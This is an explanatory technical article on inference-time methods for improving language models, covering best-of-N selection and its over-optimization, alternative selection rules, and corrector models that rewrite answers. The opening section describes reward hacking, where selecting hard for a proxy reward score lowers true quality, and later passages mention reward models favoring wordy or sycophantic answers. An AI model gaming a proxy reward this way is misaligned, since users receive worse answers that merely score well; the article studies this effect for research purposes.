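This reward model scores 99.9% of the answers correctly, but with enough draws, best-of-N almost always returns one that it scored wrongly. Researchers call this problem, in which the reward score keeps rising while true quality falls, over-optimization or reward hacking. In the best-known study of it, published in 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton treated one reward model's scores as the truth and trained other reward models on its labels. They found that selecting harder for the trained models' scores eventually lowered the true score.

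The same thing happens when a reward model guides training. In an experiment from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a model's independently measured quality peaked at 803 Elo points and then fell to 501 as training continued.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out when best-of-N fails. Their result uses two quantities. The first is the reward model's error ε, the root-mean-square difference between its scores and true quality over the target model's answers. The second is coverage, $C$, which is large when the target model rarely writes the answers we want. If the aim is to return only good answers and 1% of the model's answers are good, $C$ is 100. With rewards between 0 and $R$, best-of-N falls short of the ideal by at most a constant times

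$$\frac{R\,C\,\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

The first term shrinks with more draws because a good answer is more likely to be among them. The second grows because selection can make a rare, misjudged answer up to N times as likely. At the best N, the guaranteed shortfall is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the best possible selection rule achieves $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, these are 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring the other factors. A user can't calculate the best N because $\varepsilon$ and $C$ are unknown and differ from prompt to prompt.

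### A more cautious rule

Huang and colleagues propose a different rule, inference-time pessimism, that also needs only answers and scores. It gives each answer the weight

$$w(y) = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{r(x,y) - \lambda}{\beta}\Big),$$

with λ set so that the weights of the N answers average 1. It then goes through the answers one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. The weight rises in a straight line with the score, whereas in the RLHF target it rises exponentially, so one extreme score can't dominate.

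In the example above, with β = 0.1, λ is about 0.02. Ordinary answers then have a weight of 0, good answers 9.8 and misjudged answers 19.8. Good answers are a hundred times as common as misjudged ones, so the rule returns a good answer 98% of the time, and drawing thousands more answers does not change this.

The next table compares the two rules on Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Each cell gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to answering once, first for best-of-8,192 and then for the cautious rule.

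| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU mathematics and chemistry | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 point on GSM8K, 4 on MATH and 5 to 6 on MMLU, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The cautious rule helped most clearly with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-N made Phi-3-Mini worse and the cautious rule did not. The comparison favors the cautious rule, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N.

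Few users of a closed model would pay for thousands of answers to one prompt. Choosing among sixteen answers can raise the probability of any given answer at most sixteenfold, so a reward model mistake that affects one answer in 1,000 can affect at most 1.6% of the selected answers. With so few answers to choose from, the reward model's common mistakes, such as a general preference for long answers, matter more.

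### Judging answers from other model families

A user of a closed model usually has to rely on a reward model that someone else built for other models. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of unseen preference pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher, with ties counting as half. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which accuracy was 72.3% on familiar kinds of prompts and answers but was very sensitive to changes in the answers. According to the survey, one cause is that models write in different styles. In reasoning tasks, for example, Llama models tend to write a few structured steps, while Qwen models write at greater length.

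Even so, reward models seem to work fairly well across families when they only have to choose among one model's answers. The Gemma and Llama reward models in the table above both improved Phi-3-Mini, which belongs to neither family. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, in which 113 reward models chose among sixteen answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a Llama model, on seven benchmarks. The quality of the chosen answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 itself, which uses answers from 20 models. A user can therefore pick a reward model by its RewardBench 2 score with some confidence, at least for a target model like Tulu 3 8B SFT.

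Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favor answers from the model they were built on. This does less harm in best-of-N than in a comparison between models, because all the answers come from the same target model and an equal bonus doesn't change their ranking. But the bonus may differ between answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether reward scores depend on how closely an answer matches a particular model's style, and advises developers to account for this when they pair a reward model with a target model.

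Other biases do affect selection across families. *BiasReducer* (2026) used a reward model based on Mistral 7B to choose among answers from Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Editing the reward model to remove its biases made the chosen answers less wordy and less sycophantic without lowering their quality.

Reward models transfer to other models less reliably when they are used for training than when they are used to choose among answers. Malik and colleagues ran PPO on Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 reward models. Those built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave much worse results than those built on Tulu models, even though both come from the same Llama base model. The same reward models worked well for best-of-N. Training probably exposes more of a reward model's errors because it moves the trained model further from its original answers.

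Training can still work when the reward model and the model being trained come from different families. *HumblePRM* (2026) used two small Qwen reward models to train Gemma 4 E4B to recognize when an image is too ambiguous to support a confident answer. The one that scored each reasoning step raised Gemma's accuracy on ambiguous images from 59.0% to 63.6%, while the one that scored only the outcome lowered it to 55.4%.

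*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that a reward model's accuracy on other models' answers can be a misleading guide to its accuracy on the target model's answers. A user can check the latter by marking the better answer in a few dozen pairs from the target model and counting how often the reward model agrees.

### What preference data alone can teach

Most theory about best-of-N assumes the reward model is given. Hanneke and colleagues study when a learner can instead learn to choose from labelled answers alone. In their setup, the target model generates several answers to each training prompt, and each answer is labelled good or bad. The learner must then pick a good answer from a new set, with a chance of error no higher than the user specifies.

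Whether this is possible depends on what the learner may assume about people's taste. Suppose people judge all answers by one rule, either that good answers are shorter than some limit or that they are longer than some limit, and the learner doesn't know which. In a single pair, either answer could be the good one, but across two pairs, the short answer can't win in one and the long answer in the other, because the same rule applies to both. The "alignment dimension" is the largest number of pairs for which every combination of winners is possible, so here it is 1.

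Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible if and only if this dimension is finite. If taste could follow any pattern, labels on past prompts would not help predict the labels on a new one, however much data was collected. Their procedure learns to compare two answers at a time, then runs a tournament among the candidates. The theory assumes that each answer is either good or bad, so it does not account for disagreement between people.

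### Weak-to-strong search

Best-of-N wastes effort when an answer goes wrong early, because it finishes every answer before scoring any of them. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, score unfinished answers with a pair of small models, one aligned and one not:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log \pi_{\text{small}}^{+}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{small}}^{-}(y \mid x)$$

Proxy tuning uses the same ratio, but here the ratio ranks passages that the target model has already written, so the target's token probabilities don't have to change. The small models can read each passage as plain text and split it into their own tokens, so the models don't need a shared vocabulary.

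The search keeps $W$ partial answers. In each round, the target model generates $K$ continuations of $L$ tokens for each one, the small models score all $W \times K$ results, and the best $W$ go on to the next round. With $W = 1$ and no limit on $L$, the method is ordinary best-of-N.

On a summarization task, steering Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with a pair of 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models worked almost as well as fine-tuning the Llama models directly. The next table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with two 7B models as guides, Zephyr and its unaligned version.

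| Target | Before | After | Gain in points | Relative gain | Gain in Elo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.4 | 37.9 | 3.5 | 10% | 26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (closed) | 16.0 | 20.1 | 4.1 | 26% | 48 |

Zephyr's own win rate is only about 10%, so a weak guide improved much stronger models. The gains are modest but are direct evidence that a pair of small open models can improve a closed model's full answers.

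However, the search needs a target model that can continue a half-written answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct could do this because it was built to continue any text it received. Each request had to include the whole text so far, so Zhou and colleagues used long passages of 100 tokens to limit the cost. If a chat interface always starts a new reply, users can only score finished answers. Best-of-N with the same score brought little or no improvement over the stronger target models. The score is also a DPO-style implicit reward, and according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, such rewards lose up to 7% of their accuracy on another model's answers, more than ordinary reward models do.

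### Preferences that no score can represent

Every method so far gives each answer one score, which assumes that preferences never form a cycle. A group's preferences can form one even when each member's are consistent. Suppose two readers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, two rank them C, A, B, and one ranks them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C |
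| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 50% |

Most readers prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No scores can reproduce these preferences, because A would have to score both higher and lower than C. If we fit the Bradley-Terry model to them, A gets the highest score, so best-of-N would always return A. The model also predicts that A beats C 57% of the time, although A actually loses to C 60% of the time.

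*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) treats the choice as a game in which two players each pick an answer and the player whose answer readers prefer wins. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a random mixture of answers that no opponent can beat more than half the time. In the example, the mixture returns A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%, and each answer wins exactly half the time against it.

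Their first algorithm, Best-of-Nash, works in four steps:

1. Draw N answers from the target model.
2. Ask a preference model for the probability that each answer beats each of the others.
3. Solve a linear program to find the mixture whose worst result against any single answer is as good as possible.
4. Pick an answer at random according to the mixture.

The second algorithm, Nash mirror descent, replaces the linear program with repeated small updates. It starts with equal weights. In each round, it multiplies each answer's weight by $\exp(p/\beta)$, where $p$ is the answer's win rate against the current mixture, and then rescales the weights. In the example, weight moves first to A and then to C, which beats A. The algorithm takes an extra look-ahead step in each round to damp this cycling, and it returns the average of the weights over all rounds. It runs much faster than the linear program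 when N is large.

Both algorithms come with a guarantee. Let ε be the preference model's root-mean-square error, and let $C$ be 1 divided by the probability of the target model's least likely answer. If N is at least $4C\log(2/\varepsilon)$, no opponent beats Best-of-Nash's mixture more often than

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{3}{2}\,\varepsilon\, C.$$

For mirror descent, 3/2 becomes 5/2. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from the constant. But the guarantee is useful only when there are very few possible answers. With ten equally likely answers and ε = 0.02, it takes 185 draws to guarantee that no opponent wins more than 80% of the time. A 200-token answer whose tokens have an average probability of 0.7 has a total probability of about $10^{-31}$, so for ordinary text $C$ is far too large for the guarantee to be useful, and the case for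 the method rests on experiments.

In the main experiments, an 8B Llama model with only supervised training generated 64 answers to each of 100 prompts per dataset. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then compared the chosen answers with the datasets' reference answers. The last column gives results for a simpler rule that returns the answer with the highest average win rate against the other 63.

| Dataset | One answer | Best-of-Nash | Nash mirror descent | Highest average win rate |
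| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9 | 73.5 | 73.1 | 72.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9 | 48.8 | 46.7 | 45.7 |

Choosing among 64 answers clearly helps, but using the equilibrium adds at most 3 points over the simpler rule, which is well within sampling error for 100 prompts. Cycles were also uncommon. In 73.8% of the sets of answers that Hosseini and colleagues checked on one dataset, the answer with the highest average also beat every other answer directly, so the two rules agreed. In a separate test with 128 answers per prompt, Best-of-Nash won 68% of comparisons, ordinary best-of-N with a Bradley-Terry reward model won 64%, and a single answer won 47%. The 4-point gap between the first two is too small to show that the equilibrium is better than a score. The preference model in these tests may also understate real cycles, since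 it learned to predict one overall preference rather than the views of separate groups.

The method worked across model families. A Llama preference model raised the win rate of Qwen3-0.6B from 34.2% to 50.5%, compared with 41.5% for fine-tuning Qwen on the same kind of preferences. The main drawback is the number of comparisons. Comparing every pair among 64 answers takes 2,016 comparisons, whereas a reward model would need only 64 scores. However, a small preference model may be enough, since one with 0.4B parameters did about as well as an 8B one on summaries.

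### Using the target model's own probabilities

A general reward model doesn't know what a particular user wants. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, handle preferences that the user states in the prompt, such as a dislike of games in a request for ways to study mathematics. They score each answer by how much more likely the stated preference $p$ makes it:

$$S(y) = \lambda \log \pi(y \mid x, p) - (\lambda - 1)\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

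At λ = 1, the score is the answer's ordinary log probability. Zhang and colleagues use λ = 20, which puts far more weight on the preference. Suppose one answer has a log probability of −100 without the preference in the prompt and −98 with it, while another has −90 and −91. The first scores −60 and the second −110, so REAR chooses the first, although the second is more likely under both prompts.

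The next table gives scores on PrefEval, which tests whether a model respects preferences the user has stated. Best-of-N chose from 16 answers. The tree search, which scores answers as the model writes them, used about as much computation.

| Model and task | One answer | Model judges its own answers | Best-of-N with REAR | Tree search with REAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, open answers | 67.0 | 69.0 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
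| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 71.5 | 74.7 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, open answers | 74.6 | 74.6 | 78.4 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 76.4 | 77.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |

The Llama results use the same λ as the Qwen results, which is good evidence that the setting transfers between these two families. On Qwen, best-of-N did better with REAR than with Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B, a separate reward model, on three of four tasks.

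REAR needs no training or second model, but it does need access to token probabilities. The log probabilities that some providers return with a new answer are not enough, because REAR also needs the probability of that same answer under a second prompt that leaves out the preference. With text-only access, a user can instead use a separate reward model or ask the target model to judge its own answers, which gained at most 3.2 points in these tests.

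## Rewriting the answer with a second model

A corrector is a second model that rewrites the target model's answer. Unlike best-of-N, which can only return an answer the target has already written, a corrector can return text that the target would probably never write. It needs only text access to the target, but it can replace a good answer with a worse one.

### How Aligner learns to correct

Most correctors follow the design of *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024). *Aligner* collected 27,000 questions and answered them with open models from the Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2 families. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, people wrote 27% and Llama 2 70B Chat wrote 7%. The two models were instructed to remove harmful content with as few changes as possible and to leave harmless answers unchanged. This produced about 50,000 triples of a question $x$, an original answer $y_o$ and a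 corrected answer $y_c$.

The corrector $\mu$ is an ordinary language model that reads the question and the original answer and learns to write the corrected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Aligner}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \mu(y_c \mid y_o, x)\big]$$

This is the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning, with the original answer added to the prompt. Ji and colleagues justify it with an inequality. The target and corrector together can arrive at $y_c$ from any draft the target might write, so their total probability of producing it is at least the probability of one route:

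$$\pi'(y_c \mid x) \;\geq\; \mu(y_c \mid y_o, x)\;\pi_{\text{target}}(y_o \mid x)$$

Training raises the first factor on the right, but the second is close to zero if another model wrote $y_o$. The inequality therefore guarantees almost nothing about a new target, and evidence of transfer has to come from experiments.

The corrector first trains on examples in which the "corrected" answer is identical to the original. This warm-up teaches it to copy, so later training on actual corrections only has to teach it where to change the original. Ji and colleagues tried warm-ups on 2% to 50% of the data. The warm-up improved the final corrector, but they could not determine the best amount.

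### Aligner's results on 11 models

Ji and colleagues trained correctors with 2B, 7B and 13B parameters, once each, and applied them to 11 target models. GPT-4 and human annotators compared the corrected answers with the originals. The reported gain is

$$\omega = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{all comparisons}},$$

so a gain of 17.5% is a win rate of about 59%, counting ties as half, or 61 Elo points. The table gives the 7B corrector's gains on six of the targets and the average for all 11.

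| Target | Empathy | Dialogue reasoning | Helpfulness, BeaverTails | Helpfulness, HarmfulQA | Harmlessness, BeaverTails | Harmlessness, HarmfulQA | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 27.7 | 6.2 | 18.6 | 16.3 | 25.8 | 28.0 | −1.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.6 | 6.8 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 2 | 90.4 | 10.4 | 58.4 | 69.4 | 30.3 | 42.1 | 2.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 99.4 | 78.7 | 34.9 | 38.2 | 47.0 | 70.7 | 11.8 |
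| Vicuna 33B | 89.3 | 58.5 | 51.0 | −1.0 | 55.9 | 33.6 | 3.2 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 95.0 | 70.1 | 5.2 | −6.6 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Average of 11 | 82.5 | 55.2 | 27.6 | 16.1 | 21.2 | 26.4 | 4.0 |

The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 68.9% in helpfulness, but that figure averages the first two columns, empathy and dialogue reasoning. On BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, the two datasets where the judges actually compared helpfulness, the average gain was 21.9%. Ji and colleagues also set aside 4,300 prompts from the empathy dataset for training, so the empathy test may have been unusually similar to the corrector's training data.

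Some targets got worse on HarmfulQA, where helpfulness fell by 6.6% for Llama 2 70B Chat, 5.7% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 1.0% for Vicuna 33B. With 700 prompts per dataset, the 95% interval can be as wide as ±7.4 points, so these losses may be noise. All four of Llama 2 70B Chat's results on the two safety datasets may also be noise.

Six of the 11 targets had written original answers for the training data, which makes them weak tests of transfer. Claude 2 is the only target from a developer whose models wrote none of the answers or corrections. It also has the largest gains in helpfulness, but much of that gain probably comes from turning very short refusals into longer ones. Correction made Claude 2's answers more than three times as long on average, whereas GPT-4's grew by about 60%. Length can't be the whole explanation for Aligner's gains, because Alpaca's answers stayed the same length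 and those of the Llama 2 chat models became about a quarter shorter. In a double-blind check on four targets, people also gave the 2B corrector scores close to those GPT-4 gave.

On AlpacaEval 2, the 2B corrector raised GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled win rate from 55.0% to 58.3%, a gain of 23 Elo points. This is the most useful result in the paper, because a 2B model improved one of the strongest closed models of its time on general requests. The gain is small, though, and some of it may come from the judge's preference for familiar style, since GPT-4 wrote the largest share of the corrections.

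Ji and colleagues report that Aligner beat best-of-5 and best-of-10 on the eight open targets. Its average lead was larger over best-of-10 than over best-of-5 on all seven measures, which is odd because more draws should make best-of-N harder to beat, unless the method for choosing among them is poor. This comparison is therefore not strong evidence against best-of-N.

### Objectives in the prompt

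Aligner always edits towards the same idea of a helpful and harmless answer. *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained a corrector that takes a list of objectives along with the question and the answer. Its training data came from existing preference pairs with a separate label for each objective. If one answer is more honest and the other follows the instructions better, the pair yields one training example that rewrites the second answer into the first to improve honesty, and another that does the reverse to improve instruction following.

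MetaAligner first learns to copy answers, as Aligner does. It then trains on pairs of answers that are equally good on the stated objectives, and finally on pairs in which one answer is better. Leaving out the second step lowered the average win rate by about 3.5 points. The next table shows how many points MetaAligner added to each target model's win rate against the reference answers in UltraFeedback, averaged over four objectives.

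| Target | 1.1B corrector | 7B corrector | 13B corrector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 9.4 | 32.3 | 37.1 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.1 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.7 | 25.7 | 35.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.3 | 21.0 | 36.4 |

The corrector's size matters a lot. The 1.1B version barely helped the two closed models, and on HH-RLHF it lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's harmlessness by 3.8 points, while the 7B version raised it by 19.2 points. Within most model families, gains also shrank as the target models got larger.

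The gains of 20 to 40 points that a Llama 2 model achieved over Claude 3 Sonnet deserve some suspicion, because GPT-4 both judged the answers and labelled UltraFeedback, and the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions. The ranking of corrector sizes is more believable than the magnitude of the gains.

The main advantage of written objectives is that users can add new ones without retraining. Yang and colleagues added six to the prompt, one at a time, and applied MetaAligner to answers from Llama 2 70B Chat. With the 7B corrector, win rates rose by 25.2 points for specificity, 17.5 for readability and 14.5 for factual accuracy. However, asking for fairness made the answers less readable and less factual. The 1.1B corrector barely improved answers on most of the new objectives, probably because it could not follow the descriptions well enough.

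### Correcting one sentence at a time

*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji et al., 2025) corrects each sentence as the target model writes it, rather than waiting for the full answer, so an early error can be fixed before later sentences build on it. The corrector either copies the sentence or rewrites it, and the target continues from the corrected text. The loss is the same as Aligner's, except that the corrector also reads the answer so far and produces only the next sentence.

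This leaves more of the work to the target model. On mathematics problems, an 8B corrector raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B Instruct by 3.5%. A 70B corrector raised it by 3.6% after correcting 15 sentences and by 4.1% after 20. The small corrector seems to have been enough to return the target to correct reasoning.

When a 2B model corrected Llama 2 70B Chat, harmlessness kept rising as it corrected more sentences, but helpfulness eventually fell because the answers became too wordy. The peak gain in helpfulness is uncertain because the paper gives it as 41.2% in one place and 76.1% in another.

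The target model must be able to continue a half-written answer, which also made it hard to run weak-to-strong search on closed chat models. Aligner and MetaAligner don't have this requirement.

### Letting the target revise its own answer

Instead of using a second model, a user can ask the target model to criticize and rewrite its own answer. This self-critique needs no training, so it is a baseline that a corrector should beat. Ji and colleagues tested it along with a similar set of prompts from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for revising answers according to written principles.

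| Target | Helpfulness: constitutional prompts | Self-critique | Aligner 7B | Harmlessness: constitutional prompts | Self-critique | Aligner 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 20.0 | 26.6 | 17.5 | 9.7 | 15.3 | 26.9 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | −0.5 | 15.0 | 17.8 | 27.4 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| Alpaca2 7B | 20.0 | 30.1 | 36.6 | 24.1 | 14.4 | 58.9 |
| Beaver 7B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 15.4 | 7.7 | −11.6 | 9.0 |

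Ji and colleagues conclude that Aligner surpasses both baselines, but both improved the helpfulness of GPT-4, the strongest target, more than Aligner did. This makes sense because a weak model is a poor critic of its own work, while GPT-4 could already write a better answer when prompted. Aligner's clearest advantage for GPT-4 is in harmlessness, for which it had learned a specific standard.

A second model can outperform self-refinement when the target model is weaker. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the 7B MetaAligner beat self-refinement by Llama 2 70B Chat on six of seven objectives, using about a tenth of the inference compute.

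#### Test-time preference optimization

Self-critique gives the target no outside information about what people prefer. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, supply it with a reward model. Their method, TPO, works as follows:

1. The target writes five answers, and the reward model scores them.
2. The target reads the best and the worst answer and explains why one is better.
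3. It turns the explanation into instructions for improvement.
4. It writes five new answers that follow the instructions, and the reward model scores them too.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat with the best and worst answers found so far, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer from any round.

Li and colleagues call the explanation a "textual loss" and the instructions a "textual gradient", by analogy with training. The analogy is loose because following the instructions is not guaranteed to raise the score. The table shows results after two rounds, with 15 answers in total.

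| Target | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3 70B SFT | 16.8 → 40.5 | 27.8 → 33.0 | 44.1 → 69.7 | 61.8 → 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 34.9 → 48.5 | 36.9 → 39.1 | 59.0 → 69.5 | 66.4 → 71.6 |
| Mistral Small 22B | 38.5 → 60.5 | 45.7 → 53.4 | 53.8 → 72.2 | 57.6 → 62.2 |

Controlling for answer length removes most of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. For Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the gain falls from 13.6 points to 2.2. The improvement on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, is better evidence because making an answer longer doesn't necessarily make it correct.

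Li and colleagues also used TPO's reward model to build preference pairs for training Tulu 3 70B SFT with DPO. The trained model scored 32.3 on the length-controlled measure, about the same as TPO's 33.0. TPO scored much higher on MATH-500 (71.2 against 63.4), though the DPO model gave only one answer per problem.

The written criticism seems to improve answers beyond what extra sampling achieves. GPT-4 preferred TPO's answers to best-of-30 in 65.2% of comparisons and to best-of-60 in 57.5%, although TPO sampled only 15 answers. However, these comparisons did not control for length, and advice to be more comprehensive tends to lengthen answers.

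TPO also needs a target model that can use criticism. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the average reward of the new answers fell from round to round. TPO keeps the first five drafts and returns whichever answer scored highest, so in the worst case the extra rounds waste compute and the user gets the same answer as with best-of-5.

#### Combining several answers

One draft may explain a point clearly while another has the right facts. *Textual Self-Attention Network* (Mo, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, TSAN, for combining such drafts. It keeps the four highest-scoring answers, and a language model writes an analysis of each one's strengths and weaknesses, then merges them into a new answer. A critique of the merged answer is used to write four revised versions. The reward model scores everything, and the next round starts from the new top four. The name refers to the attention mechanism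 in transformers, with the question as the "query" and the drafts as "keys" and "values", but TSAN uses only prompts and involves no training.

| Target | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard v2.0 | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3-Plus (closed) | 68.4 → 71.7 | 65.1 → 57.6 | 47.3 → 72.1 | 90.0 → 90.8 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 70.3 → 75.9 | 61.6 → 67.9 | 72.5 → 82.8 | 96.0 → 97.6 |
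| gpt-oss 20B, with TPO instead | 70.3 → 72.7 | 61.6 → 63.9 | 72.5 → 75.2 | 96.0 → 95.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 4-bit | 18.2 → 23.2 | 21.7 → 26.5 | 6.8 → 10.4 | 24.0 → 38.0 |

The results for gpt-oss 20B, OpenAI's small open model, are the most encouraging. The model was already strong, but TSAN improved all four of its scores in the table and beat TPO on each. The differences on MATH-500 are only a few problems, so they could be luck.

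With TSAN, Alibaba's closed model Qwen-3-Plus gained almost 25 points on Arena-Hard, the chat benchmark that Mo and colleagues emphasize, but its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell by 7.5 points. The simplest explanation is that the merged answers were much longer, which the length correction penalized. But Qwen's average reward on HH-RLHF also fell, from 2.47 to 1.96, which is hard to explain because TSAN returns the answer its reward model scored highest.

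The Llama baseline is a bigger problem. The unmodified Llama 3.1 70B Instruct solved 24.0% of MATH-500 here and 66.4% in Li and colleagues' tests. Compressing the weights to 4 bits is unlikely to explain such a large gap, especially as Mistral Small, which isn't labelled as 4-bit, also scored 27.6% here and 57.6% there. Even with TSAN, Llama scored far below the 66.4% that the unmodified model reached in Li and colleagues' tests. TSAN may have been repairing answers that were cut off or that the scoring program couldn't read.

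TSAN raised the reward of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model that got worse under TPO. Mo and colleagues suggest that a small model finds it easier to compare concrete answers than to act on abstract criticism. That is plausible, but the evidence is a single curve of reward scores.

### When a correction helps and when it does harm

Suppose the target is right with probability $a$. The corrector fixes a wrong answer with probability $f$ and spoils a right one with probability $d$. Accuracy improves only if

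$$(1-a)\,f > a\,d.$$

A corrector that fixed 20% of wrong answers and spoiled 3% of right ones would raise a target model's accuracy from 60% to 66%, but would lower a 95% accuracy to 93%. The more accurate the target model is, the more important it is that the corrector leaves correct answers unchanged.

Aligner's results on tasks with a correct answer fit this. On TruthfulQA, the 7B corrector improved Alpaca's results by 11.8% and worsened GPT-4's by 1.2%, though that loss is well within sampling error. On MATH, the gains were 9.4% for Alpaca and 0.1% for GPT-4. A 7B Llama 2 model could not have checked GPT-4's mathematics, so its best option was to copy GPT-4's answer, which it apparently did most of the time.

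A weak corrector is more likely to help with preferences than with problem-solving, because recognizing a curt or careless answer is easier than solving the problem behind it. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 answered a request with "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." The 13B corrector also refused, but gave its reasons and suggested alternatives. Writing such an answer doesn't take great ability, although some users would prefer the short refusal.

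Another of their examples shows a correction going wrong. A user was proud of building a shelf from odd parts, and Llama 2 70B Chat congratulated the user and offered to help. The 13B corrector copied most of this reply, then added a barely grammatical sentence of more than 50 words about helping people achieve their goals.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) measured how often correctors rewrite answers that were already safe. It counted an answer as changed when the new version had little overlap with the old. One 7B corrector rewrote almost everything. Another 7B corrector used Aligner's prompt template, and on a set of responses from the XSTest safety suite, only 46% to 54% of the answers it changed were harmful. The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that it substantially rewrote 16% to 22% of the harmless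 answers. Some of those edits may have been improvements, since the corrector was also supposed to make answers more helpful.

A corrector can avoid most of these edits by first classifying the answer as harmful or harmless. Azmat and colleagues trained a 2B model to output "Yes" or "No" before any correction. On the same responses, 91% of the answers it flagged were harmful, but it missed 22% of the harmful answers. On BeaverTails, it missed 33%.

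They also found that a corrector may not need special training. Llama 3 8B Instruct, with only a prompt asking it to correct the answer, beat the 7B corrector on all six sets of prompts according to a panel of language-model judges, and on five of six according to a panel of reward models. The judges within each panel often disagreed, and all the original answers came from unaligned base models, which are easy to improve. Still, the Aligner and MetaAligner papers should have included a general chat model with a good prompt as a baseline.

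A corrector's owner can also adjust how much it edits. Ji and colleagues found a direction in Aligner's hidden states that controls this. Varying how much of it they added changed the amount of editing almost linearly, from near-copying to heavy rewriting. Lighter editing might suit a stronger target model, but they measured only the amount of editing, not its effect on quality.

### Delay and cost

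A corrector like Aligner can't start until the target has finished, so the user waits for two answers and can't read the first one as it appears. Copying an answer takes as long as rewriting it, because the corrector generates every token again. In Azmat and colleagues' tests on one A100 GPU, the 7B correctors took about 20 seconds for a batch of 16 answers and the 2B corrector took 11 to 14. The extra computation is modest if the target is large, since a 7B model needs about a tenth as much per token as a 70B model.

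The corrector needs to be trained only once, regardless of the target model. Yang and colleagues used 243 GPU-hours to train their 7B corrector for all of their datasets, compared with 406 to train a single 7B target with a multi-objective version of DPO. The corrector saves more compute with each additional target, because DPO has to be run again for each one.

TPO and TSAN need no training, but they call the target many times. Two rounds of TPO produce 15 answers and four pieces of written feedback. Many of these calls can run in parallel, but seven have to run one after another. Three rounds of TSAN produce 19 answers, and about 16 calls have to wait for an earlier one. Users of a closed model pay the target's price for every call.

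Li and colleagues estimate that TPO takes 9.3 PFLOPs (quadrillion arithmetic operations) per prompt, while DPO on their 70B model took 72,840. DPO training runs only once, but TPO runs on every prompt, so its total compute exceeds DPO's after about 7,800 prompts. TSAN, at 11.8 PFLOPs per prompt, exceeds it after about 6,200. The large reduction in compute that they report therefore holds only for smaller numbers of prompts, and a busy service would pass either threshold within hours. These methods make more sense for occasional important requests, or when the user can't train the target model.

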